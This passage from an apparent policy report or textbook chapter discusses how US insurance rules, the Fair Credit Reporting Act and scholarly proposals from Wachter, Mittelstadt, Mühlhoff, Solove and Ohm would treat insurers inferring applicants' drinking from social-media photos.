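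The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older federal law, may be more useful to someone who loses a job or an insurance policy. It covers companies that compile reports on people for decisions about employment, insurance or credit, and the FTC has applied it to firms that gather material from social media. In 2012 Spokeo, which sold online profiles to employers, paid $800,000 to settle charges under this law. An insurer that rejects an applicant because of such a report must tell the applicant, who can see the report and dispute errors. These rights generally don't apply when an insurer examines the photos with its own software, because it isn't using an outside report.

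### What insurers have to show

US states regulate insurance, and several have rules on outside data. In 2019, after investigating life insurers, New York's financial regulator told them not to use an outside data source unless they could show that it didn't unfairly discriminate. Insurers can't rely on a vendor's assurance of this, and they have to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or a higher price. The regulator issued broader guidance on AI in July 2024.

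A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. The state's rules for life insurers, in force since November 2023, explicitly cover social media habits. They require insurers to oversee their models and report to the state on that oversight. Colorado extended the rules to car and health insurers in 2025. Many other states have adopted a model bulletin on AI from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, which sets similar expectations for oversight but creates no new ban.

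These rules target discrimination more than the inference itself. An insurer whose software estimated drinking accurately, and equally well for every protected group, could probably use the estimate in most states. Life insurers can already legally ask applicants how much they drink and charge heavy drinkers more. A bigger obstacle is that photo-based estimates are inaccurate, and an insurer would struggle to justify basing a price on a flag that is usually wrong.

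### Should the law regulate inferences directly?

Several scholars think these laws focus too much on how organisations collect data and too little on what they infer from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify, but still influence important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference.

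An insurer would have trouble justifying the use of party photos to price policies on all three points. People post these photos for their friends to see, not for underwriters to use. Drinking is relevant to life insurance, but photos from one evening are weak evidence of how much someone usually drinks. The insurer would also struggle to find a model much more reliable than the Dartmouth one. A clinic could more easily justify using that model if it did so only to offer patients an optional questionnaire.

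Under the proposal, somebody must decide what is "normatively acceptable", and judges, regulators and insurers would disagree about that. Companies would also resist explaining their methods, citing trade secrets. In practice, the right to challenge an inference helps only people who know the inference was made. The duty to justify inferences in advance is therefore more valuable than the right to challenge them, provided that a regulator reads the justifications.

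The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff doubts that individual rights can solve the problem. In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), he argues that a prediction can violate someone's privacy even if it uses nothing they meant to keep secret, because the prediction comes from comparing them with thousands of other people. The volunteers in the previous section's example could consent for themselves, but not for the man whose drinking the insurer estimated.

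Mühlhoff argues for protecting people collectively and regulating the ability to make such predictions. In later work with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier, he proposes extending the GDPR's purpose limitation principle to trained models, even anonymous ones. Researchers who trained a model to study drinking could then not give it to an insurer. This would close a gap in the GDPR, which doesn't cover a model's weights until someone applies them.

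Regulating the models that make these inferences would work best for specialised models with a known owner. A general vision-language model has no single purpose, and anyone can run an openly available one without asking its developer. Even a simple regression is hard to control once a paper has published its weights, and forbidding researchers to publish them would make their results harder to check. Regulators would also need a way to separate harmful predictions from the many that people want, such as a warning that a mole in a photo looks like cancer.

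Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should drop special categories and focus on the harm or risk that a use of data creates. He reasons that algorithms can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary data that the categories either cover nearly everything or become arbitrary. The European rulings support his argument, because if a partner's name and an order for cough medicine are special category data, a great many photos could be too.

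Under a harm-based law, the same drinking score could be acceptable for sending someone a leaflet and unlawful for raising their premium. Nobody would have to decide whether "rarely exercises" is information about health or about a hobby. But companies would be less certain in advance about what is lawful, because it is easier to check whether a file contains a diagnosis than to predict what harm a score will do. They would also have an incentive to judge the risk small. Paul Ohm, another American legal scholar, argued in *Sensitive Information* (2015) for keeping and updating the categories, because some kinds of information reliably lead to serious harm.

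Some objections to inference, such as Zimmer's argument about dignity, don't concern harm in Solove's sense. A law that requires harm or risk would be hard to apply to someone who privately estimates how much a neighbour drinks and never acts on it. The GDPR wouldn't apply either if the estimate stayed within the household.
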